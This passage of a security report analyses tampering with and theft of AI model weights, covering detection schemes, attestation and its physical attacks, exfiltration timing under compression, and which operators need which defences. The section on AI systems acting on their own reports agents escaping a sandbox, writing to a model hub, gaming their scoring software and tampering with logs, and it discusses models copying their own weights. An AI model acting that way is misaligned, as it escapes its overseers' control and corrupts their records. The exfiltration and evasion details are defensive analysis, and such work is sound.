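The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the weights, but did not test one who adapts to the check. An attacker who knew the test input could look for a weight change that does not alter the test's result, so the operator should keep the input secret and vary it. A single input may also miss changes to weights it doesn't use, for example in a mixture-of-experts model. Hashing avoids this weakness because it reads every weight.

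### Codes hidden in the weights

Another approach stores an error-correcting code inside the model. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) identify the layers where errors do the most damage and compute check bits for the most significant bits of those weights. They hide the check bits in the least significant bits of layers that tolerate errors better, so the model needs no extra memory. A secret key controls how the software hides the check bits and which weights it groups together, so an attacker can't easily put too many errors in one group.

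The researchers tested SANAI on ten image networks and ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. In 20 trials on Qwen2-0.5B with 1 to 100 flips, it detected every attack, repaired the damage exactly and raised no false alarms. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SilentStriker attack used 160 flips to cut accuracy on the MMLU exam from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits are wrong, but the language models' exam scores fell further. With 6% of bits wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. The researchers say these runs understate the method's performance because they stored some check bits in the same layers as the errors. Such high error rates matter more for failing hardware than for tampering, since the attacks described earlier flip only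 a tiny fraction of a model's bits.

Limited coverage is a more serious problem for security. Without extra memory, SANAI can fully protect at most about 48% of a model. In one test on ImageNet, it protected a tenth of ResNet-18 and repaired every error in that part, but bit flips elsewhere still left the model with 1.5% accuracy.

The protection also depends on keeping the key secret, because an attacker who obtained it could alter the weights and write matching check bits. The team designed a hardware version of the check that would add 0.41% to the area of a small AI chip, but it only detects errors and leaves the repair to software.

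### Monitoring inside the chip

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors the results that pass between a model's layers. Counters in the chip record statistics for each layer, such as how many values are close to zero, and a small classifier decides whether the statistics look normal.

BARE-AI detected up to 98% of attacks on image models. For language models, the rate ranged from 74% on BERT-Large, an older model, to 95% on a small Qwen model. When attacks on image models were designed to keep the statistics looking normal, it still detected at least 93.8% of them. It caught only 70% to 75% of flips in the mantissa, which holds the digits of a weight. The tests mostly used attacks that damage accuracy, and a backdoor that hardly affects ordinary inputs might be harder to detect.

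False alarms would be a problem in a busy service. With a single random flip, the false alarm rate was 4.2%. If that rate applied to every request, a service answering a million requests a day would get about 42,000 false alarms. The operator would need a second check, such as a hash of the weights, before taking a model offline.

BARE-AI repairs a model by resetting unusual weights to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. Llama-3.2-1B recovered only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack.

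| Proposal | Models tested | Detection | Cost | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Fix | Ten versions of language models, 1 to 30 billion weights | 91.1% to 99.8% of random single flips | 1.0% to 7.7% slower | Knows the weights |
| SANAI | Ten image networks and ten language models, up to 13 billion weights | All 20 trials on Qwen2-0.5B | 0.41% more chip area for the hardware version | Knows the weights but not the key |
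| BARE-AI | Image networks and small language models | Up to 98% for image models, 74% to 95% for language models | About 10% slower, by estimate | Knows the weights and the monitor's design but cannot reach trusted firmware |

BARE-AI emulated the counters on a GPU and estimated the slowdown from a chip design, so the detection rates and the slowdown estimate come from different set-ups. None of the three proposals has evidence from a frontier-scale model.

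### Alarms on memory errors

On cards with ECC, an operator can also set an alarm for when corrected errors suddenly rise on one card but stay steady on similar cards. Such a rise could be a sign of Rowhammer. The card already counts corrected errors, so this check adds almost no overhead.

The alarm cannot work when ECC is off, and Yamamoto and Matsuura note in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* that GPUs with GDDR memory often let customers turn it off. An operator should therefore set a second alarm for changes to the ECC setting. The count also misses changes made with ordinary write commands, as in the page-table attacks on GPUs.

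### When the checker runs on a compromised host

Hashing, test inputs and error alarms usually depend on software on the same machine as the model. An intruder with root access can disable that software or make it always report success. They can also give it a clean copy of the weights to check while the model uses an altered copy.

The operator can make this harder by sending the server a fresh random number and asking for a digest of that number and the weights together. The intruder can't reuse an old answer, but can still compute the right one if they have kept a clean copy of the weights.

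BARE-AI avoids part of this problem by putting the monitor in the chip. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is not susceptible to Rowhammer. But BARE-AI acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the chip's trusted firmware can reconfigure the monitor. Another option is to run the model and the checker in a virtual machine that the hardware prevents the host from accessing.

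### Confidential computing and attestation

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs, but its H100 still depends on TDX or SEV-SNP for the security of the whole system (*When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

The protection also depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer B100 encrypts both.

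A customer can ask for proof, called attestation, that the protection is active. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing digests of what it loads. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the GPU provides a separate signed report. Certificates from the chip makers show that the signing keys are genuine. The customer has to trust the chip makers, but no longer has to rely on the hosting company's account of what it is running.

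Asad and Grunseid found that running models this way on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs reduced output by about 1% to 3% when they had configured the software well, but by 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. They did not test whether the protection was secure. They work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting a low figure.

Encrypted loading ran at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, each reload of the model with 140 gigabytes of weights, split over two GPUs, would take at least seven seconds, which is a small part of a typical reload time.

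### Linking a report to particular weights

The measurement at start-up doesn't normally include the weights, because the server loads them later. Cai and colleagues describe a way to include them. The hardware measures the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. The start-up program checks the disk that holds the inference software, and the inference software checks the digest of the weights. The signed measurement then covers the whole chain, because changing any of the checking software would change the measurement or cause a check to fail.

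The customer first verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published software. The inference software must be open so that outsiders can inspect it and work out the correct measurement. The customer then compares the digest of the weights with the developer's. To make sure their messages reach the protected machine, the customer also checks that the connection uses an encryption key that the software created inside that machine.

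Anyone can compute the correct digest for an open model. A closed model's customer can check that the digest stays the same from day to day, but can only tell whether it was correct initially if the developer publishes the correct digest.

Cai and colleagues tried this kind of protection with Llama-3-8B on one H100. Total output fell by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with only one request at a time, so a quiet server loses a larger share of its output.

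Attestation at start-up, like a signature check at load time, does not detect later changes to the weights. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the inference software, or if the approved software already includes a malicious package, the weights can change while the report remains valid. The protected software could rehash the weights at random times and include the latest digest in a new report. This would expose a change made from outside that software, but an intruder inside it could fake the result. Confidential computing therefore protects best against a compromised host and much less against flaws in the customer's own software.

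### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on these systems. The systems are meant to guarantee privacy and correct results on servers that users do not control, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between its processor and memory to record the traffic.

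The device costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used it to extract secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines. The encryption is deterministic, according to SC Media, so encrypting the same data in the same way always gives the same result. Repeated patterns in the encrypted traffic can therefore reveal information.

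An attacker who has an attestation key can sign false reports. The researchers showed that they could use extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI models without any of the promised safeguards. A dishonest hosting company could presumably use the same method to serve altered weights while sending its customers apparently valid reports with the right digest.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix. Customers therefore have to rely on the physical security of the data centre. Attestation is still useful against a remote intruder, who can't attach a device to the memory. It gives less assurance about the hosting company, whose staff can open the servers.

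### Harm while the weights stay intact

An attacker can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, and a check of the weights would not detect this. GPUBreach, for example, altered library code in GPU memory. Yan, Qiu and Zhang describe FrameFlip, an earlier attack in which one flipped bit in a shared mathematics library could corrupt every model that used it.

Very few bits in such a library have this effect. Yan, Qiu and Zhang reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program chooses between two paths, and tested the library with an image classifier. Only 85 of the changes reduced accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. As with weights, the attacker has to know which bits matter. Yan, Qiu and Zhang propose adding random dummy operations that move the important bits to unpredictable positions. Operators can also hash the in-memory library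 code, which is usually far smaller than the weights.

Cached data is another target. Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. An engine can process that text once, keep the intermediate results in GPU memory and reuse them for every request that begins the same way. vLLM does this by default. A change to the cached results can then affect many users, even if the weights are correct.

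Yamamoto and Matsuura's simulated bit flips, described earlier, were in this cache. They tested two models with 8 billion weights each. Some flips made the output collapse, but flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number nearly always left the altered answers coherent. In one case, an answer describing a labelled atom gave "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" as example names instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium". Only answers to requests that shared the corrupted text changed. The damage did not fade over the next 100 requests, and in the worst case it changed every answer.

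In this experiment, the attacker can corrupt the answer but can't choose the new one. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can corrupt a particular piece of this shared cache. But an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could write to the cache as easily as to the weights.

Yamamoto and Matsuura also built a defence that records a digest when the engine stores a block of results and checks it each time the engine reuses the block. If the digests differ, the engine discards the block and computes it again. The check caught all 120 flips in their trial and gave no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips.

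They measured no slowdown, but they sent one request at a time on a machine where the processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 mebibytes per block from the GPU, which would probably slow a busy service. In April 2026 they offered the code to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

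## How modification compares with theft

Hashing the weights in memory would not reveal theft, because copying a model does not change its weights. Some of the main defences against theft are equally unhelpful against tampering. Both attacks often start with an intruder or insider gaining access to the weights, but after that the attacks have different requirements.

| | Theft | Modification |
|---|---|---|
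| Access needed | Permission to read all the weights, and a way to get them out | Permission to write to some of them, or a hardware fault that changes them |
| Prior knowledge | Where the weights are | Little for sabotage, but usually the weights themselves for a backdoor |
| Data moved | The whole model, outwards | Anything from a few bits to a whole checkpoint, inwards |
| Time | Minutes to months, depending on the connection | Seconds to hours once the attacker has write access |
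| Persistence | Permanent | Until someone restores a clean copy |
| Chance of detection | Highest while the data is leaving | Continues for as long as the change is in place |
| Reversibility | None | The operator can restore the weights but not undo what the model did |
| Gain | Use of the model without its owner's restrictions | Influence over the people who rely on it |

### Getting a terabyte out

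The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and RAND (2024) argues that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Copying a 1-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the operator limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying takes about 9.3 days, which gives a security team some time to notice. RAND includes physical limits of this kind among the measures developers would need against the most capable attackers.

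The limit has to cover all the servers together. A thief who controlled 1,000 servers, each able to send 10 megabits per second, could send a thousandth of the model from each and finish in 13 minutes.

A thief can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100. Engineers who compress a model for everyday use need it to run efficiently afterwards, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training.

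| Size of the stolen copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Compressed 16 times | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Compressed 100 times | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

If the attacker compresses the model 100-fold, stealing it under the limit takes no longer than stealing the uncompressed model over an unlimited connection. To make the theft take nine days again, the operator would have to cut the limit to 0.1 megabits per second. That would serve at most 36,000 users at the ten pages of text per user per day that Brown and colleagues assume, or about 700 if each user also received one image.

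The evidence for the lower end of the range is better. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, and its MMLU score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Qwen2-7B, which got far less training after compression, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The most extreme figure, for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not fully test how well that model still worked.

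If the operator both limits and inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a system with 1.8 trillion weights. Under their assumptions, the theft would take about 118 days if users received text and images, or less than four days with 32-fold compression. If users received only text, it would take 16 years, or six months with the same compression.

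A defender can slow this down by checking the model's answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the model's calculations, including its random choices of words, and flag answers that the model was unlikely to have given. They estimate that this would increase the time a thief needs to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model undetected from about a day to more than 200 days.

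This check would also help detect tampering, since an altered model's answers may differ from the genuine model's. TOPLOC, the provider's record of its calculations described earlier, shows only that a text is consistent with the genuine model. With the random choices fixed, the verifier can test whether the genuine model would have written that exact text, so even a plausible false statement should be detectable. A backdoor would still go undetected until the verifier checked an answer to a prompt containing the trigger.

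### Getting a change in

Limits on outgoing data do not stop a modification. Flipping a bit moves no model data. Someone who replaces a whole checkpoint may have to bring in a terabyte, but many operators routinely download large models, so the traffic could look normal.

An attacker may not need to send the whole file. In work by Dabholkar and colleagues, agents installed backdoors in small image models by changing less than 0.03% of the weights. Nobody has shown that the same share would be enough for a 1-terabyte model with 500 billion weights, but if it were, the attacker would have to send 150 million new values and their positions. That is about 1 gigabyte, which takes 14 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second.

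These limits can still hinder someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a closed model, because they usually have to study the weights first. They could copy the model out, which would involve the same delay as any theft, or study it on the victim's own GPUs, where someone might notice the extra load. Theft may therefore often be the first stage of a precise modification to a closed model. Sabotage rarely requires theft, and an attacker who targets an open model can download it.

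### The risk of discovery

A thief has to avoid discovery only until the copy is complete, whereas someone who alters a model has to avoid it for as long as the change is meant to work. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for theft. If the defender has a chance p of noticing the attack on any given day, an attack lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

They assume that p is 0.1%. The 118-day theft then succeeds 89% of the time, and the four-day theft more than 99% of the time.

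By the same formula, a backdoor that has to stay in place for 180 days would survive 84% of the time if the daily chance of discovery were 0.1%, but only 16% of the time if regular checks of the weights raised that chance to 1%. The formula is crude, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how a busier attacker is easier to spot. But it shows why even modest checks help more against a lasting change than against a quick theft.

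Discovery also helps more after tampering than after theft, because an operator can reload clean weights within minutes, while a company cannot recover a secret once it has been stolen. The harm the altered model has already done may be much harder to reverse. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a state subverting a widely used coding model and going unnoticed for nine months. Every system updated with the model's code during that time becomes suspect, and companies rewrite years of work. In their scenario the state uses poisoned data, but a replaced checkpoint could do the same damage.

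The victim of a theft may never find out, especially if the thief uses the model privately. Brown and colleagues suggest hiding a watermark in the weights that records when and where each copy was made, so that the owner of a stolen model could trace the leak. Their watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. Giving each server's copy a different watermark would complicate the integrity checks described earlier, because each copy would have a different digest and the operator would need a separate reference for each.

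### RAND's focus on secrecy

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and set out five levels of security for weights. Its report treats the weights as a secret to protect and covers only theft, copying and mimicry. RAND acknowledges that the integrity of the weights matters but leaves that subject to others.

A good argument for that choice is that the weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and once someone has them, running the model is cheap. RAND also thought it more practical to protect the weights than the training data, much of which is public, or the architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

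RAND's urgent recommendations for preventing theft include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, guarding against insiders and adopting confidential computing. These measures would also make tampering harder. RAND's advice on hardening interfaces against copying would help less, because an interface that prevents bulk reading might still accept a small unauthorised change.

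RAND also says that once a developer has published a model, there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it. That is true for keeping the weights secret, but there is still value in protecting copies from tampering.

### Banerjee and Aarne's ranking

Banerjee and Aarne wrote partly to fill this gap, but they give direct changes to weights a surprisingly low priority. They consider poisoned training data the main way to attack a model's integrity, and think direct changes are relatively easy to detect. They make an exception for model swaps, which worry them.

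Their argument about logged error rates applies better to crude damage to a developer's own snapshots than to a small change to a copy in a server's memory. OneFlip, for example, lowered its image classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.06%, which would hardly show in such a log.

In the study by Dabholkar and colleagues, an auditing agent identified every altered model just by reading its weights. This is some evidence that even targeted changes may be easy to find if the attacker hasn't tried to hide them. However, such checks protect a model only if its operators run them.

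The ranking may still be right for other reasons. Anyone can put malicious text on a public website without breaking into anything, and a poisoned model passes every later check of its signature. But the attacker can't tell whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect, which is why Banerjee and Aarne themselves compare poisoning public data to "spray and pray". Someone with write access to the weights can test a change before installing it. More people will therefore probably attempt poisoning, but modification is more likely to do exactly what the attacker wants.

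The exception for model swaps also covers some small direct changes, because an attacker can edit a few weights on their own computer and then substitute the edited file for the original. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at every stage, which would catch this substitution on disk. Neither that recommendation nor their argument about error rates deals with changes in memory.

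### Which attack would suit whom

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main threats to integrity because criminals want money, and tampering pays poorly compared with stealing weights or with ransomware. They consider one scheme, in which an attacker buys shares and then biases a model used by financial firms towards those shares, but they think it too uncertain to be worth the effort.

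Stolen weights may be hard to sell too. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that Banerjee calls hastily written, argues that a thief could not undercut the developer's service without comparable hardware. A state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but probably less if open models are only a few months behind. A criminal choosing between theft and modification would still do better with theft, because it yields something to sell. Most criminals would probably take passwords and other credentials instead, as the malware campaigns on model hubs did.

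A competing AI company would also rather steal a copy of a model than tamper with it. According to Banerjee, the weights would reveal the model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. An unreleased model could be worth far more if it sped up the thief's own research. Sabotage would make sense mainly in a close race. Banerjee and Aarne think it quite plausible that the United States or China would then plant bugs in the other's training systems, which would slow the rival without changing finished weights.

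Insiders can steal the weights or modify them, and their choice will depend on their motive. Limits on outgoing data do little to stop someone who can copy files to a portable drive, a case that Brown and colleagues exclude from their model. An employee recruited by a foreign government might be asked for a copy, while one with a grievance might find it quicker to damage the weights. A senior executive can already use the model, so has little reason to steal it, but might want to make it secretly loyal to them. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on integrity as moderately likely. They add that American law clearly covers espionage for a foreign government, but they know of no case testing whether computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

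States have the strongest reasons for both theft and modification, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attack a model's integrity. A state that is behind in AI would want to steal a copy of a model. One that wants to infiltrate its rivals' institutions would gain more from subverting a model they use, for example by making a coding assistant add security flaws or a drone ignore targets with a certain marking. States have sabotaged important technology before, although Banerjee and Aarne thought they were unlikely to sabotage AI until it becomes more central to weapons.

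A state that wanted both to steal a model's weights and to modify them would probably steal them first. It could use the copy to prepare a precise change, and it would already have the weights if someone discovered the tampering and the developer tightened its security.

### AI systems acting on their own

An AI system might copy its own weights to an unmonitored computer to operate without its developer's restrictions. Banerjee includes this among the reasons for theft. Banerjee and Aarne describe the corresponding form of tampering, in which a model interferes with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. In early 2026, they thought that models probably could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

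The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for material that would help them pass a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was running the test in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI, they obtained accounts with write access to the hub, copied private data, and replaced a trusted software image in a cache inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement.

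The agents therefore both copied and tampered, depending on what seemed useful. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents also worked for days on tricking the software that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs. An agent like this might alter a model's weights if that were the easiest way to finish its task, even if it had no lasting goal and no wish to harm the model's users.

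### The public record

Theft has slightly more documented cases than modification. RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, or two by a looser count, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

There appears to be no public case of an attacker altering a deployed model's weights to harm its users. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on integrity are already happening, but their example is data poisoning. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the planted text let users get around the model's safeguards. The July 2026 intruders had enough access to change at least some models, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed the public ones.

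How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Suppose that each case has a chance d of becoming public. If n cases have occurred, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If half of all cases became public, the chance of five cases all staying secret would be about 3%. If only one in ten did, that chance would be 59%, and even 28 cases would have about a 5% chance of all staying secret. Nobody knows d, the share of cases that become public, but for changes in memory it is surely low. Few operators hash their weights while a model runs, reloading the model erases the evidence, and an intruder with root access can alter the logs.

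Even large searches may have looked for something else, as Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face did. California's law doesn't fill the gap either, because it counts tampering as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a covert change may never do so.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against crude sabotage than against subtle tampering, because users would complain if a popular model suddenly produced nonsense, and someone would probably investigate. It also suggests that tampering is not yet a routine criminal business, since attacks on that scale tend to leave victims who talk. It is very weak evidence about whether a state has quietly altered a few models.

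### The falling cost of breaking in

Breaking into a company's network has become much easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April of that year.

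Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models also built and repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

These figures do not show what it would cost to break into an AI company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older of the two models failed against fully hardened targets.

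Cheap intrusion helps both thieves and tamperers, but thieves still have to copy the weights out. At 10 megabits per second, copying an uncompressed terabyte takes about 14 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in, so copying can now be the slowest part of a theft when outgoing data is limited. Tampering has no equivalent delay. Preparing the change may also be cheap, since the agents in the study by Dabholkar and colleagues installed each backdoor for less than $30, although only in small models.

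Staying hidden is the harder part of a covert modification, and AI has improved less at it. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI-driven intruder might therefore get in and change a model with little effort but be caught before the change had achieved much. Being caught would matter less to a thief who had already finished copying the weights.

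### The routes in order of realism

The order below reflects a judgement of how likely people are to use each route in the next few years, not how much harm it could do. Theft would rank near the top because leading models have already leaked and more kinds of attacker have a reason to attempt it.

1. An inference provider or reseller serves a cheaper or altered model to save money. It needs no break-in, and audits have found services whose answers look like those of a different model. The motive is rarely to subvert the customer's work.
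2. Someone with write access replaces a checkpoint at the developer, on a hub or in a provider's storage. A stolen credential or a willing insider may be enough, the change survives restarts, and one file can reach many servers. Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps on real services.
3. An intruder with root access, or a compromised software package, rewrites the weights in a server's memory. Attackers have obtained both kinds of access in practice. But the change disappears when the operator reloads the model, so an attacker who can also reach the stored file will usually prefer to change that.
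4. An attacker alters a model on phones or other devices. This works on real apps, but the attacker normally has to persuade each victim to install the altered copy. Taking over the maker's updates would reach far more people and is much harder.
5. A program uses Rowhammer to take control of a GPU and then rewrites the weights. Researchers have taken over workstation cards in this way, but the attacker has to run code on a vulnerable card that also holds the target model, and ordinary software flaws usually offer an easier way in.
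6. An attacker flips a few chosen bits to plant a backdoor in a frontier model. They would have to know the weights, find weak memory cells in exactly the right places and avoid damaging anything else. Nobody has publicly done this.

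## Which operators need to defend, and against what

Few operators need every defence described so far. Which ones an operator needs depends mostly on who can run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights, and who can replace the stored files.

| Operator | Most realistic route | Defences to buy first | Reasonable to leave aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer on dedicated machines | An insider, or an intruder using an engineer's account, replaces a checkpoint | Two-person approval; signatures checked at every load; hashing of weights in memory | Rowhammer |
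| Cloud company that rents shared GPUs | A customer escapes from a container and takes over the host | Fast updates and virtual machines; ECC and IOMMU on; no card-sharing between strangers | Backdoors made from a few chosen bit flips |
| Inference provider | An intruder gets in through the serving software or a stolen credential and swaps a model | Fast updates; read-only storage with digest checks; attestation for sensitive customers | Rowhammer, if customers can only send prompts |
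| Organisation hosting an open model | Staff download an altered or look-alike model | Verified downloads of an exact version; tests of the quantised copy | Theft of the weights |
| University with a shared cluster | A user, or someone with a user's password, gains root access | Fast updates; ECC and IOMMU on; one user per GPU | Attestation |
| Device maker | An attacker distributes altered copies of an app or, less often, takes over the update system | Well-guarded signing keys; a digest check whenever the device loads a model | Lasers and other laboratory equipment |
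| User in medicine, defence or infrastructure | A supplier serves a different or altered model | Direct purchase from a known supplier; regular tests; safety limits outside the model | Bit flips, unless the user runs the hardware |

### A small cloud company with shared GDDR6 cards

A company might time-slice each of its 20 RTX A6000 cards among four customers, who all run their own programs in containers. This is close to the setting in *GPUHammer*, where the attacker's and victim's data are in the same bank of GPU memory.

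An attacker is still most likely to get in through a container escape, so the company should update its container toolkit and GPU driver promptly and give each customer a virtual machine. These steps mainly take staff time. A virtual machine would help contain a takeover but would not by itself stop bits from flipping on a shared GPU.

The company should also turn on the IOMMU and ECC. In the *GPUHammer* tests on this model of card, ECC slowed AI models by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also takes up 6.25% of the memory, so each customer would have 11.25 gigabytes instead of 12. To do the same amount of work as before, the company would need between

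20 ÷ 0.97 = 20.6 and 20 ÷ 0.90 = 22.2 cards

In practice, that means buying one to three more. In return, ECC would stop every published Rowhammer attack on this card except GPUThor. The company also has to prevent customers from turning ECC off. *GPUHammer* notes that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off from inside their virtual machines.

With ECC on, a careless attack is easy to notice. Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error would interrupt all four customers. They estimate one every 20 minutes on the more vulnerable A5000.

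The expensive defence is to stop unrelated customers from sharing a GPU. The GPUThor researchers recommend this, according to The Next Web, but it conflicts with the business of small cloud providers, which sell shared GPU time by the hour. The company would need four times as many GPUs to give each of its 80 customers their own around the clock.

It can spend much less by treating customers differently. Suppose 50 of them only want answers from popular open models. The company could run those models itself and accept prompts instead of programs, which would take 13 cards at four customers per card. Another 20 run training jobs that can wait their turn. Each could have a whole card for a quarter of the time, which would take five cards. The remaining 10 need a card all day. The total is

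13 + 5 + 10 = 28 cards

That is 40% more than the company has now. Between customers, the company would have to clear the card's memory and restart the machine from a clean copy of its software, in case the last customer had taken it over.

When the company replaces its cards, it could choose ones that support MIG's hardware partitions. According to *GPUHammer*, these partitions use separate memory channels, so two customers' data never share a bank. This blocks the cross-customer attack that the paper demonstrated. The paper leaves other attacks on MIG for future work, so MIG support is a good reason to prefer these cards but does not guarantee protection.

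### A developer serving a closed model

A developer might run 500 copies of a closed model, each on 16 data-centre GPUs with HBM. The model has 500 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 1 terabyte, and customers can only send it prompts.

This developer has little reason to spend money on defences against Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, although error correction inside the memory may have hidden some. More importantly, an attacker would first have to run a program on one of the developer's GPUs. The developer should keep outside code off these machines, for example by running the code that its model writes for users somewhere else. The Next Web points out that a software package or an AI agent's sandbox can bring untrusted code onto a card that no other customer uses.

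The greater danger is someone with permission to replace the checkpoint, because a single replacement could reach all 500 copies. The developer should require two people to approve any new checkpoint. It should also sign the exact version that passed its safety tests and have every server verify the signature before loading the checkpoint. The people who deploy models should not control the signing key. These measures take staff time and may delay urgent fixes. The hardest part may be getting senior staff to follow the same rules.

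Checking the weights in memory takes little GPU time by comparison. Each GPU can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model takes about 0.02 seconds. Even if hashing took ten times as long, an hourly check would use about 0.005% of the GPUs' time. Copies that run on the same arrangement of GPUs should produce the same digest, so a single altered copy would have a different digest from the rest. Comparing copies would not reveal a change to the checkpoint that all of them load, so the developer still needs the signature check.

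Reloading every copy once a day would cost more. At 300 seconds per reload, each copy would be out of service 0.35% of the time. To make up for this, the developer would need about two extra copies, or 32 GPUs on top of its 8,000. It could reasonably reload less often if it hashed the weights regularly.

### Inference providers and hosts of open models

An inference provider whose customers only send prompts can take most of the same precautions. But it often serves many models from other developers, using server software it did not write. Updating that software quickly is therefore more urgent than defending against Rowhammer. The provider should also keep checkpoints in storage that its servers can read but not change.

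If the provider accepts customers' own models, it should run them on separate machines, because the models may contain code. The small cloud company's problems then apply to those machines.

Attestation makes sense for customers who need evidence of which weights they are using. Asad and Grunseid measured a 1% to 3% loss of output on well-configured servers, which is small enough to accept. *GPUHammer* adds that NVIDIA's version assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so unrelated customers do not share a card. Attestation is less useful to a customer who distrusts the provider's own staff.

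A bank that runs an open model on its own server mainly needs to check that it has the right file. Verifying a download takes minutes, and keeping a verified copy protects the bank from later changes on the hub. The bank should then test the quantised version on tasks like its own.

The bank can ignore theft of the weights, since anyone can download them. If it rents a GPU, it should ask whether strangers share the card and whether ECC is on. If it runs only trusted software on its own machine, it can reasonably ignore Rowhammer.

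### University clusters

Universities can't keep outside programs off a shared cluster, because the cluster exists to run researchers' programs. OSG, the research computing consortium, sent its members advice on GPUThor on 25 August 2026, the day the paper came out. Most of it was a list of things to check.

OSG advised administrators to list their GPUs and confirm that ECC was on wherever the card supported it. They were also to check that the IOMMU was both on and restricting the GPU's access to main memory, because an IOMMU can be on in a mode that lets devices through. OSG also passed on NVIDIA's advice to watch for cards replacing damaged rows of memory with spares.

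These are sensible first steps because they are quick and need no new hardware. But OSG only told sites to review how users share GPUs. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026), an April notice from the security group of a European research computing federation, went further and advised sites to avoid sharing a GPU between customers. This is easier for many universities than for a cloud company, because a cluster can give each job a whole card and leave the other jobs in the queue for longer.

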